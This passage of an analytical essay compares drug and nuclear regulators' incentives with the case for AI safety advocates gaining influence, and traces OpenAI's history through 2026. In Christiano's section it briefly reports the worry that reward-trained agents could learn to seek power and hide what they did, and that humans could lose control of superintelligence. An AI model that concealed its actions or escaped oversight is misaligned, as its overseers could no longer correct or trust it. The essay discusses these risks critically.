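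These figures make the benefit at least three times as large as the harm, but Philipson and colleagues calculated the benefit from an economic estimate, not by counting patients who lived longer. They converted a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion into life-years at an implied rate of $100,000 per life-year. Drug producers received $11 billion to $13 billion of that gain. At the same rate, the consumers' share of $5 billion to $19 billion is worth 50,000 to 190,000 life-years, and the low end is slightly below the upper bound on the harm. Faster approval probably still helped patients on balance, but the margin is much less certain.

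Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems. He corrected his data after the FDA pointed out mistakes, and Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the new figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved just before the deadline, 15 percent later received a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases could change the result. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later found the same link, but Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations.

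Stronger evidence that hurried review lets unsafe drugs through comes from informal deadlines, such as the end of the year. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Almost 19 percent came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. Drugs approved in these busy periods caused more hospitalizations and deaths, even after allowing for the disease, the size of the market and other differences. The date of approval doesn't itself affect a drug's safety, so hurried review is the likely cause.

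Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that this rush causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They couldn't measure what patients gained from the drugs, so they leave open whether the rush does more harm than good. They also suggest that officials may be too lenient because everyone can see at once how many drugs an agency has approved, while side effects may take years to appear. If so, Miller's account of blame covers only part of what officials respond to.

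Some drugs are worth approving quickly even if more problems come to light later. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites one study in which drugs in the FDA's priority review were twice as likely as others to need label changes after approval. In another study, priority drugs gave a median health gain of 0.175 quality-adjusted life-years (about 64 days in full health), compared with 0.007 (less than three days) for drugs under standard review.

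The FDA also grants accelerated approval to drugs for serious illnesses based on early signs, such as a shrinking tumor. Between 2011 and 2020, it approved 52 new cancer drugs this way, and 36 of them later needed a safety action. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that most of these actions were new warnings and only two were withdrawals. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval, so it is unclear how many of the problems a slower review would have caught.

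### Reputation as a means and as an end

In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2010) treats the FDA's reputation as both the main source of its power and a limit on it. By reputation he means what companies, doctors, politicians and patients believe about whether the agency gets its decisions right, knows its science, follows proper procedure and acts ethically. He told the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010) that the public thinks the agency "has kept them safe".

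A reputation like this is a useful means of protecting people. If nobody trusted the FDA, patients might refuse a good vaccine, and companies might fight every request in court.

The FDA's interest in protecting its reputation can conflict with patients' safety when a drug it approved turns out to be dangerous, because acting on the danger may mean admitting a mistake. Carpenter (2006) described this conflict in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, written after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx. The office that approved new drugs also had authority over them after they reached the market, so it had to judge its own decisions. A separate drug safety office could do little more than advise it.

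Carpenter cites two insiders who thought this arrangement caused harm. John Nestor, a medical reviewer, told Congress in 1963 that questions about past decisions met with "indifference, disapproval, or even hostility". In 2004 the epidemiologist David Graham said a division that had approved a drug regarded it "as its own child". If reviewers ignored reports of side effects to avoid embarrassing the agency, they were treating its reputation as an end, because they had evidence that protecting it was hurting patients.

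Carpenter admits that this is difficult to prove, and Miller thinks Graham exaggerated the dangers of many approved drugs. Some of what looks like reluctance may also have been weak enforcement powers. By September 2004, companies had not begun 68 percent of the 1,191 studies they had promised to do after approval. The FDA could not fine them, and although it could suspend a drug's approval, that would have harmed patients who relied on the drug. Researchers could test for reluctance by giving the same side-effect reports to the reviewers who approved a drug and to equally qualified reviewers who were not involved in the approval, then seeing which group recommends a warning sooner.

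### How the US separated nuclear safety from promotion

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. An official who delayed a reactor over a safety problem was slowing an industry the agency was supposed to build. Congress dissolved the commission in 1974 and gave its promotional work to a forerunner of the Department of Energy. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Supreme Court later said the aim was to "prevent safety from being compromised by promotional concerns" (Ezell, Gamin and colleagues, 2024, *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act*).

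Separating the two jobs removed a reason to approve unsafe reactors, but it also left the regulator with little responsibility for what happens when a reactor isn't built. If a utility burns coal for five more years while it waits for a license, the pollution may kill people downwind. Because the NRC would be blamed for a reactor accident but not for these deaths, we would expect a separate regulator to be more cautious than a combined one, and perhaps too cautious.

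Congress tried to correct for this in the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. Until then, the NRC's mission was to license and regulate civilian uses of radioactive materials to give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of people's health and safety, support national defense and security, and protect the environment. The Act required the NRC to adopt a new mission statement that commits it to regulating efficiently and in a way that does not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

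NRC (2025) announced the new wording on January 24, 2025. Under it, the agency "protects public health and safety" and supports national defense and security, both "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology and radioactive materials for civilian purposes. Its licensing, oversight and regulation should be "efficient and reliable" and benefit society and the environment.

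The commissioners adopted a mission statement for the NRC that left out the phrase "unnecessarily limit", although Congress had asked for it. The wording came from *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-24-0083*. In *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*, Hanson (2025) preferred to keep the phrase because he thought it protected the NRC's independence. An agency told not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily may still limit it when safety requires, but one whose mission is to enable nuclear power might come to see a refusal as a failure.

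### Whether a nuclear regulator should count benefits

Hanson and the NRC's lawyers argued that the Act changed how the agency should work, not what it may consider. An early draft of the bill would have added improving "the general welfare" to the NRC's legal mission, but Congress dropped that provision. The final Act also required the new mission statement to be consistent with the 1974 law that separated safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. Hanson added that the NRC must issue a license once an applicant meets its requirements, so staff could not act on an instruction to benefit society as well. He also wrote that ideas about what benefits society change, whereas the agency's expertise is technical.

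Supporters of a broader mission think that leaving out nuclear power's benefits gives a false picture of safety. The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* describes the Act's purpose as advancing those benefits. The institute had earlier suggested that the NRC consider the harm to health and the climate from refusing a reactor where a fossil-fuel plant could be built instead. In *The NRC's Mission Statement*, Devanney objected that the lawyers' reading excluded the benefits of nuclear power from "public health and safety". An NRC document on the Act took the milder position that the agency should not lose sight of nuclear energy's importance while carrying out its safety mission.

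Devanney has a point, since a death from coal smoke is as bad as a death from radiation. But counting the avoided deaths for each reactor could make the regulator careless. Suppose a coal plant kills 30 people a year, and a reactor that would replace it has an expected toll of 0.1. A badly designed reactor with an expected toll of 1, ten times as high, would still save 29 lives a year, so the regulator might approve it without asking for a cheap repair. The regulator would do better to count coal deaths when deciding how long a review should take or how strict a general standard should be, then hold each reactor to that standard.

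### The NRC's rules in 2025 and 2026

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), President Trump issued Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025, ordering the agency to reform. The order directs the NRC to speed up licensing and sets timelines for it. In June 2026 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that soaring demand for power requires regulators to act faster, and he also defended the agency's autonomy (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

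The NRC is now changing many rules at once. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the agency's most consequential licensing reform in a generation. According to a letter to Nieh published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents are under revision. The letter's signatories support efficient regulation but question whether the NRC has properly evaluated the changes' combined effect on safety.

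Some of the changes should save time without much risk. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants use test data from Department of Energy or Department of War demonstration reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that applicants must still meet every requirement and identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and their own that could affect safety.

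Other changes are harder to judge. In November the NRC announced that its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including those involving "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The change spares experts from reviewing routine matters, but somebody has to decide what is routine, and a design that resembles older ones can still have a new flaw.

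The most disputed proposal, from July 2026, would drop the rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable". This rule makes plants reduce doses even when they are already below the legal limit. A plant that has cut a worker's dose from 10 units to 2 may have to consider whether it could reasonably reach 1.9. Replacing the rule with fixed thresholds might therefore save effort that protects almost nobody. But the NRC also proposes to let plants average some workers' doses over several years and sometimes request higher limits for the public. Those changes would allow doses that the present limits forbid, so they need a separate justification.

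These reforms will be difficult to learn from. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that ten years without one would be little evidence that the new rules are safe. Radiation doses and equipment failures would give earlier warning, but if they rose after 27 rulemakings, investigators might not know which change was responsible. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) describes six further bills that a House committee approved unanimously in September. They cover hearings, independent technical review and NRC staffing, among other things. More reviewers could shorten the wait for a license without changing the standard a reactor has to meet.

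The reforms are also little evidence of whether the NRC had come to value strict rules for their own sake, because it is loosening them on the president's orders. An agency that did value them that way might have obeyed too.

### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the theory developed by the political scientist Marver Bernstein and the economist George Stigler, regulation often benefits the regulated companies most, and large companies can use it against smaller rivals. Capture can therefore make a regulator stricter or more lenient, depending on what the influential companies want. The Reason Foundation review contrasts this theory with Carpenter's history, in which FDA officials pursued their own ideas of good policy and found allies to support them.

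Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011 is a well-documented case of industry capture making a regulator too lenient. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, so it had much the same conflict of interest as the US Atomic Energy Commission. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators. The regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its power.

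The commission also found that regulators had told plant operators not to worry about a long blackout, then asked the operators to write the justification. This makes an honest mistake less plausible, because regulators who had weighed the risk and found it small would have had their own reasons.

Japan replaced the agency in 2012 with an independent regulator whose stated mission is "rigorous and reliable" regulation, as Ezell and colleagues note. Japan made the same separation that the United States had made in 1974, but only after a disaster.

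### Telling caution, capture and sound judgment apart

Suppose a regulator receives 20 applications from established companies and 20 from newcomers. A panel of independent experts, who don't know what the regulator decided, would approve 10 from each group. Three regulators might decide as follows:

| Regulator | Established companies approved | Newcomers approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
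| Sound judgment | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Excessive caution | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Capture by established companies | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The captured regulator approves as many applications as the sound one, so its overall strictness wouldn't reveal the capture. A regulator captured by the whole industry might approve 16 applications from each group, and only the panel's judgment would show that this was too many.

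Regulators can also be too lenient for reasons other than serving a company. An official may approve a dangerous drug on December 30 just to finish pending work before the year ends. Political pressure can make regulators either too lenient or too strict. Miller reports that the FDA approved a dubious female condom after a cabinet secretary called it a "feminist product", and that it looked hard for reasons to block a hormone for dairy cows because Vice President Al Gore disliked it.

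Watching what changes a regulator's mind therefore helps show what drives its decisions. A regulator that fears blame will tighten its rules after a disaster that makes the news, but not after an equally deadly problem that few people notice. It will also speed up approvals once the victims of delay organize. A captured regulator will change course when influential companies want it to, and may rely on their analysis instead of doing its own. A regulator with sound judgment will respond to new evidence even when nobody is lobbying or complaining, and will try to estimate how much harm it causes by refusing as well as by approving.

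An expert panel might disagree with a cautious regulator only because the panel worries less about irreversible harm, so the two should agree beforehand on how to weigh harm against delay. The NRC also licenses too few reactors for a comparison like the one in the table, but it could compare smaller decisions, such as changes to existing licenses.

The FDA once tried something similar. Between 1992 and 1994, Miller writes, it paid the Mitre Corporation, a nonprofit consultancy, to review five supplements to earlier applications, then compared the results with its own reviews. Mitre reached the same recommendation in all five cases, took only two to four months, and charged only $20,000 to $70,000. But five cases are too few to rule out excessive caution by the FDA. If the FDA was wrong about one application in ten and Mitre was always right, there would still be a 59 percent chance that they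 agreed on all five. With 50 applications, the chance would be about 0.5 percent.

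## The argument for gaining power in order to make AI safe

The FDA and the NRC got their powers from Congress. People who worried about advanced AI had no such powers, and many of them decided to acquire influence themselves by founding labs, joining them or advising governments. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will build dangerously capable AI, whether or not careful people take part.
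2. The risk is lower if careful people build it or have influence over those who do.
3. Influence takes money, talent, secrecy and political access.
4. Acquiring these things does less harm than the influence prevents.

If all four premises are true, people who care about safety have good reason to acquire all of these things. OpenAI and Anthropic have acted on versions of this argument.

### The argument at its strongest

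Paul Christiano, who helped establish the practice of training AI models on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2026. Christiano (2026) explains in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* why he thinks the danger from AI is close. AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself, and better AI researchers would build still better ones. Six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade or so. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done.

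If people build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, they will need to get much better at alignment, or making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Otherwise, Christiano expects them to lose control permanently, and then most people could die. He puts the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and stresses that these are rough personal estimates. That works out to about 6 percent in each of the second and third years. Someone who waits to seek influence until the danger is obvious may therefore be too late.

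Unlike a bad drug, a superintelligence that had escaped human control could not be withdrawn, so waiting for proof of danger could mean waiting until the disaster had happened. If a loss of control would kill half of the world's eight billion people, someone whose influence cut its probability from 15 to 14.9 percent would save four million lives in expectation. Most objections to raising money from unpleasant investors seem minor by comparison.

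But nobody can measure a change in risk of a tenth of a percentage point, or even tell whether the risk went up or down. If the same person's influence raised the probability to 15.1 percent, the expected death toll would rise by four million, but the money, staff and meetings would look the same.

### Whether somebody else would build it anyway

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, thinks the "somebody else" was often another safety researcher. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he gives DeepMind as an example. Around 2018, the few people there who took artificial general intelligence seriously mostly trained agents in virtual worlds, and DeepMind's leaders doubted that text alone would be enough. Then Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI, where he had seen how large the unreleased language models were. He urged his new colleagues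 to catch up.

In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback that Ngo considers important for the later Gemini models. Some defended the change by arguing that language models were a safer path than agents trained by trial and reward. Researchers at both companies could then truthfully say that a rival was building language models, partly because people who shared their worries had helped it start.

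Ngo calls this pattern "jumping down the slippery slope" in an earlier post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*. People decide that an outcome is so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and then bring it about faster.

The technology might have come anyway. Ngo himself rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because he thinks she ignores how fast computing power was improving. One reader of his retrospective doubted that any feasible plan would have gone much better, since making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe. Another asked how far the objection extends, and whether people who accept it should refuse to use ChatGPT.

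The first premise is probably true if it means that somebody would have built such systems eventually. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that somebody less careful would have built them about as soon.

Some people argue instead that speeding up now prevents a more dangerous jump later. If powerful chips pile up before anyone knows how to use them well, a single discovery could suddenly make AI far more capable. Making the discovery early spreads the change over several years, but only if something else, such as the supply of chips, limits later progress. Ngo complains that safety-minded people also found reasons to speed up investment, chip production and visas for AI researchers. Each of them assumed that some other bottleneck would keep limiting progress.

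### Whether careful people lower the risk

Ngo uses "pessimization" for a tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goal, and he thinks safety researchers at the leading labs did this. They presented training on human feedback as alignment work, but it made chatbots pleasant to use and drew more money into the AI race.

Ngo also thinks joining a lab makes people less honest about it. When Christiano joined the board, Ngo objected that links with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave "in low-integrity ways". If Ngo is right, a careful person who joins a lab may improve its reputation more than its safety.

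One reader of Christiano's statement suggested that some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and give up their public voice, while others stay independent. That could work if the independent ones don't assume all is well because their friends are inside. Christiano seems to agree, since he asks the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A reader of the retrospective defended Anthropic by arguing that it has done more alignment research than whichever company would have taken its place, and that it will probably support efforts to pause.

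In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives another reason to want a careful lab in the lead. He expects safety research to go unusually fast in the first weeks or months after a system capable of general intelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. A lab six months ahead of its rivals could spend five of those months on tests and repairs. No government would have to enforce this pause, which would end once a competitor caught up. However, Bostrom notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A lab two weeks ahead can do much less with its lead, and by racing to get it, the lab has probably left everyone with less time.

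Backing one careful lab also concentrates the risk of being wrong. According to *Have we already lost?*, Anthropic had more of the field's talent than any other organization in 2024, and most of it by 2026. If the second premise is false for Anthropic, most of the field is working in the wrong place.

### What influence costs

Campaigners have gained some influence without secrecy or an AI lab of their own. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes ControlAI, which advertises to the public and sends politicians cold emails. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 have supported its campaign on extinction risks, superintelligence and binding regulation. Some people had advised it to talk about "current issues" instead. The support it won counts against the idea that politicians will listen only to insiders who soften their message,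 although advertisements cost money and supporting a campaign is not the same as passing a law.

Holding back can have disadvantages too. A researcher at ACS, an alignment group in Prague, replied to Ngo that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their reasoning. It published none of this and worked on theory, and at least until 2026 it had trouble keeping people and raising money. The same researcher pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo's warnings about AI get attention partly because he used to work at OpenAI. If he had foreseen the problems and refused to join, he might have struggled to get noticed.

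So the third premise is partly true. Money and reputation help, but secrecy is harder to defend. A lab may have good reason to hide how to build a dangerous model, but if it also hides its aims, outsiders can't check whether it still uses its influence to pursue them.

The fourth premise is that acquiring influence does less harm than the influence prevents. Ngo objects to safety-minded people gaining power under false pretenses or without the integrity to match, not to their gaining power as such. The people acquiring influence may find the harm hard to see. Joe Carlsmith left a grantmaker to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledges that owning Anthropic shares could distort his incentives, though he is arranging his finances so that he can afford to leave or see the shares lose value. A reader asked why he would take the shares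 at all, given that his own evaluation might show further training to be unsafe. In the ACS researcher's experience, people rarely decide to do harm for money, but their beliefs shift until the rewarding option seems harmless or even helpful.

One remedy is to follow simple rules, such as not lying, not hiding one's views and not making AI more capable. Readers of the retrospective disagreed about whether this would help. Someone who wants to rationalize can pick convenient rules, such as a rule of honesty that forbids lies but doesn't require volunteering bad news. But once a community has adopted a rule, it is hard to change. A person who goes by consequences alone has to keep revising their forecasts, so they can change their mind for a bad reason and sincerely believe they followed the evidence.

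### Structural power-seeking

While he was still at OpenAI, Ngo argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. He did not mean that its members are selfish, or even that they are making a mistake. His examples were:

- raising a lot of money
- seeking influence in governments and companies
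- trying to control which values AI systems learn
- favoring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants
- keeping research and trained models from being released
- recruiting high school and college students

Every effective group seeks some power. Ngo thought the safety community does so more than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions mainly by their consequences, and power helps achieve almost any outcome. Many of them also expect the rest of the world to act too late, so they feel responsible for having a plan that doesn't depend on others. The community has also drawn on a small elite with similar motives, partly because it is young and the risks are abstract.

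He gave no figures to show that the community is unusual, and environmental groups also raise money, lobby and recruit students. "The community" also includes mathematicians who have no contact with politicians. His point about urgency is more convincing. A group that believes it has three years will be more tempted to bypass other people than one that believes it has thirty, because persuading them takes time.

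Ngo predicted that the rest of the world would push back even against people who sought power for sincere reasons. Outsiders often can't tell a good reason for wanting power from an excuse, so they sensibly look at who would end up with the power. He saw signs of this backlash in criticism of billionaire funding and of labs that kept their models private, in conspiratorial press stories, and in the question of whose values AI would have. He also counted the movement to speed up open-source AI as backlash, though companies and programmers who wanted open models had their own reasons to organize. Ngo acknowledged that AI companies also seek power, but he thought the public had already taken that into account.

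Ngo later added what he thought might be his most important practical point. People who feel that it is their job to ensure that AI goes well try to control everyone else, because anyone else might ruin their plan. A group might, for example, ask a government to license large AI models, and open-source programmers who feel threatened might defeat the proposal. The group would then conclude that the public is even more reckless than it feared and start negotiating privately with officials. When a newspaper found out, the programmers would win many new supporters, and the group would become even more frightened. Ngo advised people to contribute things that make success more likely if the wider world cooperates, to do work that informs the public or prevents concentrations of power, and to care more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already worry about AI.

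One reader replied that safety advocates should also become better at winning power struggles, even though this would be uncooperative. The reply has some force, because when a company with billions of dollars lobbies against a rule, advocates who are bad at politics will probably lose however cooperative they are. *Pragmatisation the way forward*, a 2026 response to Ngo's later posts, similarly argues that even a flawed regulator has more effect on the world than a blog post with better norms. It proposes giving the field's thinkers authority over its political and financial arms, but doesn't explain why the people with the money would obey them.

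Ngo had already given a reason to doubt that advocates could keep winning. He said that as control over AI becomes more valuable, more people who are extremely good at power struggles will compete for it. By 2026 he too was saying that the community had to get "much better at handling adversarial dynamics", but he thought this started with being willing to say openly what AI companies are doing.

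### How the means becomes the end

Somebody can believe all four premises for twenty years and still end up pursuing influence for its own sake. The third premise makes this easiest because it doesn't specify how much influence is enough. The first premise also seems true as long as there is any rival, so anyone who follows the argument has a reason to acquire more influence every year.

Suppose a policy institute wants a law that requires independent testing of AI models. It spends its first three years getting to know officials. In the fourth, a ministry proposes a weak bill, and the director knows the institute would lose its access to officials if it criticized the bill in public. She decides to save that access for a more important bill. By the seventh year the institute has better access and so more to lose, and she makes the same decision about another weak bill. She hasn't changed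 her mind about anything, and either decision might be right. But if she keeps making this decision until she retires, the institute will never have used its influence to push for the testing law.

The director's influence will also feel more real to her than its purpose, as tends to happen when a purpose is hard to measure. The size of the possible disaster makes this worse, because almost any compromise looks minor beside extinction. Still, a director who compromises may be saving her influence for a more important fight rather than hoarding it. It would help to ask her at the start what kind of bill would be worth losing her access over, and then to see what she does when one comes up.

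Ngo describes something similar in himself. While writing in 2026, he came across an old post about challenging AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did this because he feared alienating OpenAI. Good relations with OpenAI were supposed to help make AI safer, but he had put protecting them ahead of discussing whether they did.

### Whether human control is worth having for itself

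The argument for influence treats control over AI as a means of avoiding disaster, but people might also want control for its own sake. Suppose an AI system could run Portugal better than its parliament does, with shorter hospital queues and lower taxes, and could prove it. Many Portuguese would probably still refuse to let it govern, because they want to make their own decisions, even if some turn out badly. Colonies have likewise demanded independence without first showing that it would make them richer.

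If self-government has this kind of value, people can reasonably accept some loss to keep it. Leaving humans in charge where an AI would decide better is then not goal displacement, because human control was part of the goal from the start. How much loss to accept is a separate question, and few parents would let their child die under a human doctor's care when an AI could have saved her.

But self-government does not justify one organization's control over AI. A farmer in Kenya can't vote for OpenAI's board or Anthropic's trustees. If one of those companies makes a decision that affects her livelihood, she has no more say in it than if a machine had made it. A lab that valued human control for its own sake would want people outside the lab to be able to overrule it. If the lab objects that outsiders would make dangerous mistakes, it is defending its control as a means to safety, and that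 defense again depends on the four premises.

A lab could also hold power temporarily to keep self-government possible, as a caretaker government does, but a lab has no election date at which it must give up that power. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause in AI development might require a strong control apparatus and push the world in a more totalitarian direction. Ngo has a related worry that campaigners for a pause don't reliably distinguish plans that would concentrate power from plans that wouldn't.

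### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below about 97 percent is worth taking. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

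Waiting may be better than launching at once, because safety research could reduce the risk. In the next version of the model, the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying at the present rate. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate of 1/40, *m*₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and *r* measures how fast the risk falls. With a starting risk of 50 percent, Bostrom's formula gives:

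| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Long delays make sense only when safety research advances at a moderate pace. If progress is very fast, the work is done soon, and if it is very slow, people die during the delay for little benefit.

By the figures in the first row, it is worth accepting an even chance that everyone dies. This result comes from adding up the remaining years of people alive today and giving no weight to anyone born later. Bostrom leaves future generations for other work and cites his 2003 paper, which showed that counting them could justify very long delays if these made extinction less likely. He also says that the newer analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls that analysis a case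 for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Interests also differ among people alive today, since a woman of 85 with heart disease has much less to gain from a ten-year wait than her granddaughter does.

A more detailed version of the model often favors developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. So even this argument for speed requires someone able to enforce the pause, and some of the influence safety advocates want could serve that purpose. The model gives much less support to permanent restriction.

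Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including "safety theater" that adds paperwork without reducing the real risks. A pause could also unintentionally outlast its usefulness. If the people who decide on deployment are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few decades may be best for them personally, and their successors will then have the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this in most cases. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

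## OpenAI's record, 2015 to 2026

In an email to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015, Sam Altman made much of the case for seeking influence over AI. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. OpenAI launched that December.

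*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this email and many later ones. Some came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI published others in its own defense. Both sides were trying to win an argument, so a topic's absence from the collection proves little.

### A nonprofit to compete with Google

In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's startups, so their income would not depend on what they built. By November Altman also wanted to require the board's approval before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

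He had thought carefully about how money could lead to bad decisions, but less about how power could. In his email, he didn't mention anyone who could overrule the five.

Founding the nonprofit meets only the first of the three conditions for goal displacement. Competing with Google was a means to safer AI, and nobody yet had evidence that competing conflicted with safety. Money is a poor explanation for founding it, since a draft of the launch announcement included the warning that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". Concern for safety and a wish to take control away from Google each explain it well.

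OpenAI also presented itself as open, but its founders did not value openness for its own sake. In January 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the other founders that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as AI got closer, but that sharing was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Two months later Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for Wired magazine that said OpenAI might eventually hold back dangerous technology. He left out the recruitment motive, which might have mattered to researchers who were about to take a pay cut to work in the open.

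### The 2017 dispute over control

By the summer of 2017, the founders believed that progress depended on computing power. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Donations seemed unlikely to pay for that, so they began negotiating with Musk to form a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk registered one on September 15.

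Two days earlier, Musk had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He would have the right to appoint four of the first seven directors. Those four would give him 25 percent of the votes on an eventual board of sixteen, which he called his minimum. Brockman understood that Musk also wanted 50 to 60 percent of the shares.

On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman objected that the plan offered Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI). Musk had said he didn't want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. The founders had wanted to prevent Demis Hassabis of DeepMind from creating an "AGI dictatorship", but the company they were designing could let Musk create one. Sutskever and Brockman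 questioned Altman too, because his reasons for wanting the chief executive's title kept changing. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from raising the problem earlier.

The first two conditions for displacement were nearly met. Control by a trusted founder was supposed to keep AI from falling under one person's power, but it could have led to that outcome. The founders noticed this conflict and dropped the plan, so the third condition was not met. Musk ended the discussions and said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others firmly committed to staying. The founders went back to the nonprofit, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

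Concern about the purpose explains this decision better than money does, since they risked losing a very rich backer. It is less clear that they objected to concentrated power as such, because each of them worried about somebody else having it. Sutskever and Brockman did offer to give up their own shares and control and to make themselves easy to fire. That offer counts in their favor, although they made it to keep Musk, and nobody accepted.

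### The promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

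A lab that wanted control for its own sake would find this promise very hard to keep, so keeping it would be strong evidence that control was only a means. But the promise is easy to avoid. The Charter names no one to decide whether a rival is careful enough, and it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Suppose a rival has a 60 percent chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI could estimate the chance at 40 percent, or agree on 60 but conclude that the rival had the wrong values, and it could be sincere either way. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective, which gives it a standing reason to keep competing.

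Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman's forecast that somebody will probably develop AGI during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. If that forecast is right, at least one lab will meet the two-year condition by January 2027. That lab could be OpenAI or Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded.

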